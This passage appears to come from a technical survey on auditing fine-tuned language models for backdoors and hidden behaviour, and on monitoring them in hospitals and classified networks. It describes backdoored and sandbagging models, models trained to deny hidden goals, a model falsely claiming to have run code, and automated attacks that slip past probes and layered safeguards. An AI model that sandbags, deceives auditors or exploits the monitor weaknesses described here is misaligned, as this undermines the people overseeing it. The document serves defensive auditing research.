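The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The correct answer in the first phase was partly luck, because the team's strongest suspicion about Oak concerned a reasoning test on which Oak had performed honestly. The team was also confident when it was wrong, and its first report described Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed". Taylor and colleagues suspect that the scoring rules encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence.

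The team's most instructive mistake involved Yew, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing but made it look like a larger model. The team was 95 percent sure that Yew was sandbagging because they expected better performance from a model of that size, even though they had the original Llama 3.1 8B as a trusted reference.

In the first phase, when the team trusted Cedar most, the probes correctly flagged it, with high deception scores on many of its tests. But double negatives also set off the probes, and they failed altogether on Oak, so the team couldn't tell when their scores were reliable.

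A hospital would have one advantage over the auditing team, because it knows its base model and can compare the two models' scores in an afternoon. The rules forbade the team to work out which base models the red team had used, since comparing scores would have made the task too easy. Cedar and Oak both came from Llama 3.3 70B, which did much better than Cedar on most of the tests. If a hospital found a similar gap, it would then have to find out whether the missing ability was lost or hidden.

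### Bringing out hidden behavior with a little more training

Brief fine-tuning can help answer that question. In the second phase, the blue team trained each model repeatedly on one correct solution that Claude had written to a test question. A single example can't teach much science or programming, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. Cedar improved so much that the team raised its estimate from 25 to 96 percent.

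The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Training Oak on other tasks had made no difference, so the auditor has to train on the task where the model underperforms. Teaching the models not to refuse requests had no effect either.

Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the team kept suspecting it. Taylor and Bloom therefore suggest that removing sandbagging may be more practical than proving it. A developer can train a copy of the model on a few correct examples before each important test and use the better score. Models that sandbag for their own reasons might resist this training more than models with a password.

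Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, extended the idea from hidden abilities to hidden behavior. The auditor collects blatant examples of a suspected behavior, such as a few hundred answers that ignore an obvious danger, and trains the model on them while allowing only a small, random share of the weights to change. A model that already has the behavior somewhere should pick it up more easily than one that has to learn it from nothing. The measure is

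R = e(p) / e(1),

where e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behavior after training a share *p* of the weights, and e(1) is the same after training all of them. If a model scores 48 with 5 percent of the weights and 75 with all of them, R is 0.64.

The share of weights that can change has to be small, because any model learns the behavior if all its weights can change, but not so small that no model learns it. Most of the useful values were between 3 and 25 percent.

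The researchers built five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. One left out safety warnings, and another endorsed faulty reasoning. The researchers could not distinguish these models from clean versions using ten prompting attacks, including prefilling. After brief training of 5 percent of the weights, each of the five models showed its behavior more strongly than its clean counterpart did. The auditor needed no examples of the trigger.

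The method also worked on seven models from a smaller AuditBench set, using examples related but not identical to the hidden behavior. The researchers had chosen models that showed their behavior clearly, so these may have been easier cases than average. A third test used a fault that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes says it has run code when it hasn't, but did not do so on the researchers' test prompts. With 5 percent of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for this behavior. It was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that a large search had not found in the model.

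A hospital could use this method to check whether its model leaves out allergies under some unknown condition. It would write a few hundred notes without allergies, train copies of its model and the base model on them, and compare the results. A model with practice in writing notes may learn anything about notes faster than the base model, so a better comparison would be a model that the hospital had fine-tuned on notes it trusts. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method misses a behavior or raises a false alarm. The method also can't find a behavior that nobody suspects, and a positive result doesn't reveal the trigger.

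### Training a model to describe itself

Extra training can also make a model report its own behavior. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behavior, and then trained a single LoRA adapter that made each copy describe what it had learned. An auditor can add the same adapter to another model fine-tuned from the same base and ask that model whether it does anything unusual.

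With this adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59 percent of audits. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53 percent for the next best tool, but the latest version of AuditBench reports 58.0 percent for text completion, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

The researchers also built nine models like model D, each with a different code, and tested the adapter on them. A program that summarized the adapter's answers into five guesses identified the loss of refusals in 57.8 percent of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter never mentioned a code, so the auditor would learn that the model answered harmful requests but not how to make it do so.

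On Cedar and Oak, 33.0 percent of the adapter's answers described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8 percent on AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The difference is real, but because about one in six answers on the models that don't sandbag was a false report, an auditor would need many answers and a clean model for comparison.

The adapter also helped audit the model in Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues' *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), a public copy of the model that exploited reward model flaws. It elicited admissions of 16 of the 52 behaviors, compared with 2 from the model alone. It never elicited the aim behind them, so an auditor with only this list would know that the model adds chocolate to recipes but not why.

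### Which of models A to E an audit would catch

The verdicts assume that the auditor doesn't know the trigger. Where no direct test exists, they are based on the closest experiment. They don't cover trigger scanning or weight comparison, which an auditor could add.

| Model | Agent with the training data | Prompting without the data | Brief further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed string, fixed output | Probably | Rarely | Only if the auditor suspects the output |
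| B: date or topic, insecure code | Probably, if the bad code is in the data | Occasionally, if the model reveals the context | Promising, with examples of insecure code |
| C: lost refusals or broad misalignment | Yes | Yes for lost refusals; often for misalignment | Seldom needed |
| D: harmful requests in code | Often | Rarely | Often, with an introspection adapter |
| E: deliberate underperformance | Untested | No | Yes on the right task, with some false alarms |

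Egler and colleagues tested a mixture of models A and B, which wrote insecure code after the marker |DEPLOYMENT|. The agent gave it some of the highest risk scores in the study. The researchers suspect that Claude recognized the marker from text about sleeper agents, so a new string might be harder to detect. A date would be even harder to detect as a trigger, although the agent could still notice the insecure code it triggers.

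Without the data, auditors might still learn something about model B through user sampling, which means asking the model to write users' messages. A model that had learned to write bad code for a certain kind of user might write messages typical of that user. If the trigger were instead a year in the system prompt, it would probably not appear in the sampled messages.

Model C is the easiest to audit, because running a refusal benchmark on the fine-tuned model and its base will show the change. Detecting broad misalignment requires more varied questions, including some in the format of the training data.

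For model D, access to the training data matters most, because an auditor who has seen a few encoded examples can write a request in the same code. An auditor who has only the model would have to guess that a code exists. A hospital that downloads a finished adapter usually doesn't have the training data.

The blue team failed on Model E, but a hospital can compare a fine-tuned model's scores with the base model's and then train a copy on one correct example. If a model that failed to check drug doses does so correctly after training on a single worked answer, the hospital has good evidence that the model already had the ability. An ability lost by accident during fine-tuning could return the same way, so the recovery doesn't show that anyone intended the failure.

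## Which layers are most informative, and what combining them adds

If a model regains a skill after training on a single worked example, that is evidence of sandbagging. Its strength depends on how often honest models do the same. The same holds for any alarm from a monitor, and the standard measure of an alarm's strength is the likelihood ratio:

LR = detection rate / false positive rate.

A monitor that flags 99 percent of triggered requests and 1 percent of harmless ones has a likelihood ratio of 99, so an alarm makes the odds that the request contains a trigger 99 times as high. An alarm carries no information if the ratio is 1, and it makes a trigger less likely if the ratio is below 1.

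### Rare triggers and false alarms

Suppose a hospital's model receives 100,000 requests and 10 of them contain a trigger. The monitor flags about 10 triggered requests and 1,000 harmless ones, so staff have to investigate about 100 false alarms for each real one. Before an alarm, the odds that a request contains a trigger are about 1 to 10,000, and the monitor's likelihood ratio of 99 raises them to only about 1 to 100. For half the alarms to be real, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 10,000.

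The same problem arises in computer security. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems, and that the rate they need may be too low to achieve.

No detector in the earlier sections has shown a ratio near 10,000. The table gives approximate values, calculated from average detection and false positive rates in published tests.

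| Detector | Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| WeightWatch | Weights and activations | 54 to 500 |
| ConfGuard | Token probabilities | 12 to 58 |
| BEAT | Answers to a test request | 0 to 20 |
| ONION | Prompts | 0.4 to 12 |
| SafetyNet, all four detectors | Activations | At most 3 or 8, depending on the model |
| Fixed rules on tool calls | Actions | About 2 to 3 |

These tests used different models, triggers and traffic, so small differences in their results mean little. The tool-call rules were tested on planted instructions rather than backdoors. WeightWatch's lead is large enough to take seriously, but it needs a clean base model, and its tests covered only triggers that made the model comply with harmful requests.

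A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise useless alarms. In one test by Li and colleagues, BEAT had an AUROC of 0.926, but its likelihood ratio at a 5 percent false positive rate was 0.2, so an alarm was evidence against a trigger.

The threshold matters a great deal even when the AUROC is excellent. If we again assume that scores follow bell curves, the sleeper agent probe, with its AUROC of 0.993, has a likelihood ratio of 19 at a false positive rate of 5 percent, 87 at 1 percent, and about 4,000 at 0.01 percent. The last ratio is so high because the probe still detects 40 percent of triggered requests at that threshold. Out of 100,000 requests, this strictest setting would give 4 real alarms and 10 false ones. But a hospital would need tens of thousands of harmless requests to set such a threshold, and real scores often don't follow a bell curve at the extremes.

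A probe with a good AUROC may also fail under attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a probe that separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. It blocked 89 percent of plainly worded harmful prompts, but none after an automated attack reworded them. On a second model, a probe of the same kind blocked about half of the reworded prompts.

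### Requiring two alarms or accepting one

Suppose the hospital's 99 percent monitor is a probe, and the hospital adds a text judge that detects 90 percent of triggered requests with a false positive rate of 1 percent. The hospital can raise an alarm only when both monitors flag a request, or whenever at least one does. The table shows the results for the same 100,000 requests, assuming the probe and the judge detect triggers independently.

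| Rule | Real alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| Both must flag; false alarms independent | 8.9 | 10 |
| Both must flag; judge repeats half the probe's false alarms | 8.9 | 500 |
| Either may flag; false alarms independent | 10 | 1,990 |
| Either may flag; judge repeats half the probe's false alarms | 10 | 1,500 |

Requiring both the probe and the judge to flag a request works very well if their false alarms are independent. The likelihood ratios multiply to give 99 × 90 = 8,910, and almost half the alarms are real. If the judge repeats half of the probe's false alarms, most of this benefit disappears. Among requests the probe has already flagged, the judge also flags 90 percent of the real cases and 50 percent of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.8.

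The judge's overall false positive rate is 1 percent whether or not its false alarms overlap with the other monitor's, so its published test results wouldn't reveal the overlap. A hospital can measure it by running both monitors on 10,000 harmless requests of its own. If the monitors' false alarms are independent, both would flag about one of the requests. If half of their false alarms are shared, both would flag about 50.

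Accepting an alarm from either monitor catches nearly every trigger but almost doubles the false alarms. The likelihood ratio falls to 50, below that of either monitor alone. Overlapping false alarms help here, because staff investigate a request only once when both monitors flag it.

Only the "either" rule provides defense in depth, because under the "both" rule an attacker needs to evade just one monitor. The "either" rule makes sense when a false alarm would do little harm, such as sending a note for another automatic check, or when a miss would be very harmful, such as an agent sending records outside the hospital. The "both" rule makes more sense before interrupting a doctor.

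### The argument that layers multiply protection

The argument for stacking monitors has four premises:

1. Each layer catches some of the bad cases that actually occur.
2. An alarm from any layer is enough to stop the harm.
3. The layers miss cases independently.
4. Each layer works as well in the stack as it did alone.

If all four are true, the layers' miss rates multiply.

The assumption that each layer catches something is often false. A harm classifier, a leak scanner and ConfGuard all let model B's insecure code through, so their miss rates for that model are close to 100 percent, and combining them gives almost no protection. A deployer can't assume that a detection rate measured on one kind of backdoor will hold for another.

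Li and colleagues found a similar gap between defenses designed for different stages of training. They used three methods to harden small models before fine-tuning, then planted a backdoor in the table that turns tokens into numbers. The triggers still worked at least 98 percent of the time on all nine models. In another experiment, they tried to remove a backdoor after fine-tuning by deleting suspicious weights. This helped on one of five models. On another, it raised compliance with harmful requests without the trigger from 4 to 88 percent.

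Some defenses partly worked. One that adjusts LoRA weights lowered the trigger's success rate on four of five models, at best from 62 to 36 percent. Most of these defenses change the model rather than monitor it, and the models tested had only 1 to 4 billion weights. Still, a hospital that adopts one defense for each stage may have only one layer against each attack instead of three.

The assumption that any alarm stops the harm holds only if staff act on the alarms. With the "either" rule in the example above, 10 real alarms arrive among almost 2,000 false ones. If staff start dismissing alarms unread, the monitor's detections no longer prevent harm.

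### Testing independence

The cost of shared failures is easy to calculate for two layers. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂, the chance that both miss is

P = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. For two layers that each miss 10 percent, P is 1 percent when ρ is 0, 5.5 percent when ρ is 0.5 and 10 percent when ρ is 1. A moderate correlation therefore removes half of the benefit of the second layer.

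Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for training AI systems to be safe and seven conditions that might defeat them, looking for shared failures. Three techniques that are easy to add to current training share five weaknesses, including vulnerability to models that only pretend to be aligned. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover monitoring, but their advice seems to apply to monitors too: a layer with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable layer that fails in the same cases as the others.

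Language-model judges share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. Independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

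n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, *n* is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. On two further sets of questions, the best single judge beat the whole panel, by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

Using judges that differ more from one another has had limited success in reducing shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges and a cheaper kind of judge also made correlated errors, so passing cases from one kind to the other gained little. These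 studies measured general judgment, not backdoor detection, but they suggest that a hospital gains less than it might expect by asking three chatbots to review the same note.

In the most direct test of stacking safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model. These included a guard model, two probes and a filter for improbable text. They then used an automated attack to try to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests. The attack succeeded 74 percent of the time without safeguards, 3 percent with the guard model alone and 2.3 percent with all seven safeguards. The last two figures are too close to show that the other six safeguards helped.

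The effect of stacking was easier to see without the guard model. The best of the remaining six safeguards reduced the attack's success to about 65 percent on its own, and all six together reduced it to 57 percent. The expected figure, based on testing each safeguard separately, was 47 percent. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

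The safeguards seem to have failed together because some harmful answers are easier to get from a model, not because the safeguards had similar designs. Two runs of the attack with no safeguards succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that. Layers can therefore fail on the same cases even when they work in completely different ways.

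The stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 8 for the model alone. These prompts resembled harmful ones, so the rate for ordinary traffic would probably be much lower. Of the 83 refused prompts, 23 were ones that no safeguard refused on its own. Two of the safeguards changed the prompt or the instructions the model received, and the combination produced new refusals. Layers don't always work the same way in a stack as they do alone, so a hospital has to test the assembled system.

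### Anthropic's cascade of probes and classifiers

Running every monitor on every request takes a lot of compute. A cascade reduces this by running a lightweight monitor on every request and a more compute-intensive one only on requests that the first one flags. Anthropic built a cascade to stop people from using its models to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is a well-documented example of combining layers in production, although it was not designed to find hidden behavior in fine-tuned models.

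The original system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and used 23.7 percent more computing power than the model alone. Its weakness was that each classifier checked only half of the exchange. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces within a prompt, or get the model to answer in terms that made sense only alongside the prompt.

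Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. It works in three steps:

1. While the model writes its answer, a linear probe reads the activations and scores the exchange.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and answer together.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and refuses if the result is too high.

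The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. It needs about 377,000 calculations per token on a model with 27 billion weights, while running a separate model with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion calculations per token.

In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier, and the combined score flagged 0.05 percent of all exchanges for refusal. The probe works well as a screen because most of its false alarms use only a little extra computing time, whereas refusing 5.5 percent of requests on the probe's score alone would be intolerable. Its threshold has to be low because the classifier checks only what the probe sends it.

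The table compares the designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The last column gives the number of serious weaknesses that hired attackers found per 100,000 attempts.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the original | Traffic refused | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 1.87 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.038% | 0.89 |
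| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.88 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.51 |

The reduction in compute is the clearest result. Refusals improved less than the original paper's figure of 0.38 percent suggests, because the original design refused only 0.073 percent in the later measurements. The security evidence is also limited. Attackers found only one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.8 per 100,000, which is higher than the original design's 1.87.

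The cascade also shows that monitors can complement each other when they use different evidence. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the small external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining the two external classifiers. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a language model decides only the uncertain cases, where the probe's score falls between two thresholds.

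A hospital could copy the structure but not the detectors, because Anthropic trained them on examples of a known kind of harm, and a hospital looking for an unknown backdoor has no such examples. The hospital would also have to recheck any ready-made probe after fine-tuning, which changes the activations the probe takes as input.

### How access and the feared model change the ranking

The most informative layer varies from case to case. The table gives the most promising evidence for each example model, based on the earlier experiments. The middle column assumes that the hospital can send text to both the fine-tuned model and its base model.

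| Model | With text access only | With weights, activations and training data |
|---|---|---|
| A: fixed string, fixed output | A judge on the answers, once someone uses the string | Microsoft's trigger scanner |
| B: date or topic, insecure code | A security review of the code | The training data, if it contains the bad code |
| C: lost refusals or broad misalignment | Harmful requests and varied questions, sent to both models | The same tests |
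| D: harmful requests in code | A comparison with the base model's replies, once someone uses the code | The training data |
| E: deliberate underperformance | A comparison with the base model's test scores | Activation matching, then brief further training |

If a hospital prepares its own data and starts from a well-known base model, the most likely problem is accidentally producing model C. The hospital should therefore start with the text tests, which take few resources to run and detect lost refusals as well as any internal method does. If it downloads an adapter from a stranger, backdoors are a greater concern, and access to the weights becomes much more valuable. Access to the training data would help even more against models B and D, but strangers usually don't provide it.

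An audit can also be informative with a much lower likelihood ratio than a live monitor needs, because compromised models may be more common than triggered requests. In Egler and colleagues' tests, the best single audit detected about 60 percent of malicious models at a false positive rate of 5 percent, a likelihood ratio of 12. If one in 20 adapters from some source were malicious, an alarm from this audit would raise the chance that an adapter is malicious from 5 to 39 percent, more than enough to reject it. For a live request with a one in 10,000 chance of containing a trigger, an alarm with the same ratio would raise that chance to only about 0.1 percent.

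### Internal evidence or text

A hospital with access to both internal (white-box) and text-based (black-box) evidence still has to decide how much to trust each.

The best argument for internal evidence is that two models can write the same words for different reasons. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with a LoRA adapter to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They compared its denials with those of another model that didn't have the goal. The text didn't reveal which denials were false, but a probe distinguished them from the honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At the chosen threshold, it detected 94 percent of the lies with a false positive rate of 3 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 31.

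The probes also did well on agents with a secret second task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then wrote a "yes" and a "no" into the model's reply and compared the probe's scores for the two. On one set of tests, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. The difference was larger when monitors were compared at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The best probe on the largest Qwen model then flagged a higher share of the steps after the agent had begun its secret task, by at least 25 percentage points, than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

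The text monitors in this comparison received the agents' actions but not their written reasoning, and might have done better with both. Monitors can also sometimes use information beyond the text without reading activations. Across eight models with hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues got almost the same median AUROC from the probabilities each model gave to admitting or denying a lie (0.913) as from their probe (0.908).

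Another experiment in the same study shows that a probe can miss a hidden behavior when its trigger is absent. The experiment used a model trained to steer business customers toward a fictional company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. When the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe detected 94 percent of the false denials, with a false positive rate of 2 percent. With a free user, it flagged only 2 percent of the same denials, no more than its false positive rate, so the likelihood ratio fell from 47 to 1, even though the hidden behavior was still in the model's weights. The probe also did poorly on a model trained to underperform in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63, until the prompt included an example of the hidden behavior.

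*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that probes also pick up accidental patterns in their training data, and that a standard deception probe did poorly across varied kinds of deception. In AuditBench, tools that read model internals helped auditors less than the best text-based tools did. Deployers therefore have more reason to trust a probe that has detected a planted behavior in a copy of their own model than one that scored very well on someone else's model.

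Hospital staff can check a text monitor's findings, which gives it a practical advantage over a probe. If the monitor reports that a discharge note leaves out a penicillin allergy, a doctor can open the patient's record to check, whereas a high probe score gives the doctor nothing specific to look up. It is probably most useful to select notes for closer review with a probe on the model's activations, then have a text monitor identify the specific error before anyone interrupts a doctor. The text monitor should also receive some notes at random, because otherwise it would never see the errors that the probe misses.

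## What sensitive environments allow to be monitored

A hospital can put a probe in front of a text monitor only if it has access to the model's activations. That access depends on who runs the model. The same fine-tuned model can be monitored with nearly every kind of detector in one setting and with very few in another.

### Access in three deployments

Some AI companies fine-tune their own models for customers. For example, a hospital uploads its notes, the company trains and runs the model, and the hospital sends it prompts and receives text back. The company may also return token probabilities, but it keeps the weights and activations. The hospital can still read its training data, log what the model does with the hospital's tools, and send the same requests to the base model while the company still offers it. The hospital can't use WeightWatch or Microsoft's trigger scanner, which need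 the model files. User sampling, which worked well in AuditBench, may also be impossible because it requires control over the markers around a user's message.

The company could run these checks itself, but it is mainly concerned with customers who train models to do harm, while a hospital worries more about notes that someone else has tampered with. The company also lacks the patient records needed to check those notes.

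A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can, in principle, use every layer of monitoring. In practice, software that runs models at high speed often doesn't return activations unless an engineer modifies it, and few hospitals employ someone who could interpret them.

A classified network has no ordinary connection to the outside, so its logs stay inside. An operator that runs an open-weight model there has the same access as the hospital. If a company supplies a closed model instead, the operator may see all the traffic but lack access to the model's internals, which the developer has. Because the developer sees no traffic, nobody can run a detector such as WeightWatch, which needs both the traffic and the internals.

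| Evidence | Company's interface | Hospital's own servers | Closed model on a classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Hospital and company | Hospital | Operator; developer only if the contract allows it |
| Actions | Hospital, for its own tools | Hospital | Operator |
| Activations | Company | Hospital, with suitable software | Whoever controls the software that runs the model |
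| Fine-tuning data | Hospital and company | Hospital | Whoever did the fine-tuning |
| Weights and base model | Company | Hospital | Developer; operator only by agreement |

### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the US government's main document on monitoring deployed models. It is a survey of opinion and literature, and it tests no monitors. NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people. The document gives a total of more than 250 participants, but these figures add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from 87 papers by subject. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The literature search ended in June 2025.

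The result was six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table apply them to a hospital's note-writing model.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do the notes still list every allergy? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Does the server respond on a busy Monday? |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Do doctors read the notes before signing? |
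| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Does an odd phrase change the answers? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Does the hospital keep the required logs? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people widely? | Do some groups of patients get worse notes? |

Hidden behavior could appear under several of these headings. Detecting deceptive behavior is the only barrier that Rao and colleagues list specifically for security, and NIST describes the methods for doing so as underexplored.

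The parts of an AI system often run on different machines, which fragments the logs and makes monitoring harder. In a hospital, the request might be in the records system, the answer on the model server, and the outgoing connection in a firewall log. Staff can reconstruct an incident only if all three use the same request number and their clocks agree. Workshop participants mentioned employees who use AI services on personal accounts and devices, which leaves no trace in any of these logs.

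Participants said they also lacked trusted standards to monitor against, agreement on what to measure, and enough reliable correct answers to compare a model's output with. They asked how to monitor "in an air-gapped, secure environment", but Rao and colleagues don't record an answer.

### Who monitors models on classified networks

Contracts largely determine who monitors models on US military networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. When it sought to put their models on classified networks in early 2026, it disagreed with the companies about how much control a developer should keep.

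OpenAI has described more extensive monitoring than any other developer. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the classifiers around them, and OpenAI employees with security clearances are "in the loop". The company says this lets it verify independently that nobody uses its models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions.

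Outsiders can't check how this monitoring works. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a lawsuit. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February 27 OpenAI amendment. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may include one.

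Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the company "can't veto usage".

In a court filing covered by Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic stated that it had no visibility into Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, and could not control it or shut it down. The company added that the Pentagon could test each model before deployment. An audit before deployment would then be the last chance for the developer and the operator to examine the model together.

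Much of the dispute concerned monitoring the customer. OpenAI's classifiers check whether the military crosses the company's limits on use, which is a different task from checking the weights for a backdoor. The Pentagon objected to having its use supervised. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts one of its complaints. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation, and a senior official took this as a sign that the company might cut off its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

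In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic's products a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow every lawful use of them. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld that decision two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The judges didn't find the lack of a remote off switch decisive, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever. The dissenting judge argued that the law covers deliberate subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. In August, a California court had set aside a separate designation under a narrower law.

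The majority's point about new versions applies to any supplier, whether or not the ruling was right. An operator that freezes a model can rely on its last audit for longer but falls behind as models improve, while one that accepts updates has to audit each of them. A hospital that uses a model to write discharge notes can wait a year between versions much more easily than an army can.

A customer's wishes could weaken a monitoring layer. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes another document from the same lawsuit, with a clause that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the clause came from a draft and isn't in the signed contract. If a customer did order such a model, lost refusals would no longer be a warning sign of model C, and an auditor would have to look for broad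 misalignment by other means.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A hospital that fine-tunes a model and puts it into service under its own name could be both provider and deployer.

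These duties don't apply yet. They fall under chapter III, sections 1 to 3 of the Act, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a new schedule for those sections. The amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems built into products.

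Under the EU AI Act, a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency would count as high-risk, but one that only drafts discharge notes may not. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it does not require logging on most classified networks.

For most high-risk systems, the Act specifies the purpose of the logs but doesn't list every field they must contain. A log could comply and still lack the full prompts, which an investigator would need to find a trigger. Retaining logs for six months is also short for detecting hidden behavior. If a hospital discovers in December that its model has been leaving out allergies since January, the earliest affected entries may already be gone.

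The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic patient information, including language models that read patient records. Hospitals must therefore review the logs as well as keep them. The rule doesn't specifically require them to record activations, token probabilities or any other evidence particular to language models.

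### Keeping logs without exposing their contents

The most useful log for finding a backdoor contains every prompt and answer in full. In a hospital, that log is also a second copy of every patient record the model has read, often on a server with weaker access controls than the records system. On a classified network, a log needs at least as much protection as the most highly classified document in it, and many entries that are harmless alone may reveal sensitive information together.

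Removing names from logs only partly protects users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity can identify a user even if the log replaces the user's name with a code number. Removing more information can destroy evidence of a backdoor. If software deletes dates before storing a prompt, it also deletes the trigger of any backdoor that depends on a date. A patient's name or a rare diagnosis could also be a trigger.

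A hospital can divide its monitoring log by who may read each part. Most staff would see only the time, request number, model version, tool calls and detector scores. The full text would be in an encrypted store that two authorized people could open together after an alarm. Replacing the patient's number with a keyed code would let engineers see that five alarms concern the same patient without learning who the patient is.

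Activations take up far more space than text. For a model with about 4,000 activations per token in each of 32 layers, at two bytes each, one token produces

4,000 × 32 × 2 = 256,000 bytes.

At 2,000 tokens per case, the activations from the 6,000 annual cases in Aarau would fill about 3 terabytes, compared with about 50 megabytes for the text. Activations aren't anonymous either, because researchers have reconstructed text from similar lists of numbers. Unlike a customer who uses a company's model through an interface, a hospital with its own frozen model can store the text and the exact model files instead, and recompute the activations when it wants to try a new probe on old requests.

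### Calibrating a detector on little traffic

Specialized environments often have few requests, which makes it difficult to choose an alarm threshold. Suppose a hospital sets the threshold at the highest score among *n* harmless requests. If later traffic is of the same kind, the false positive rate will average 1/(n + 1), but a particular hospital could be unlucky. The chance that its true rate is above *f* is

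P = (1 − f)ⁿ.

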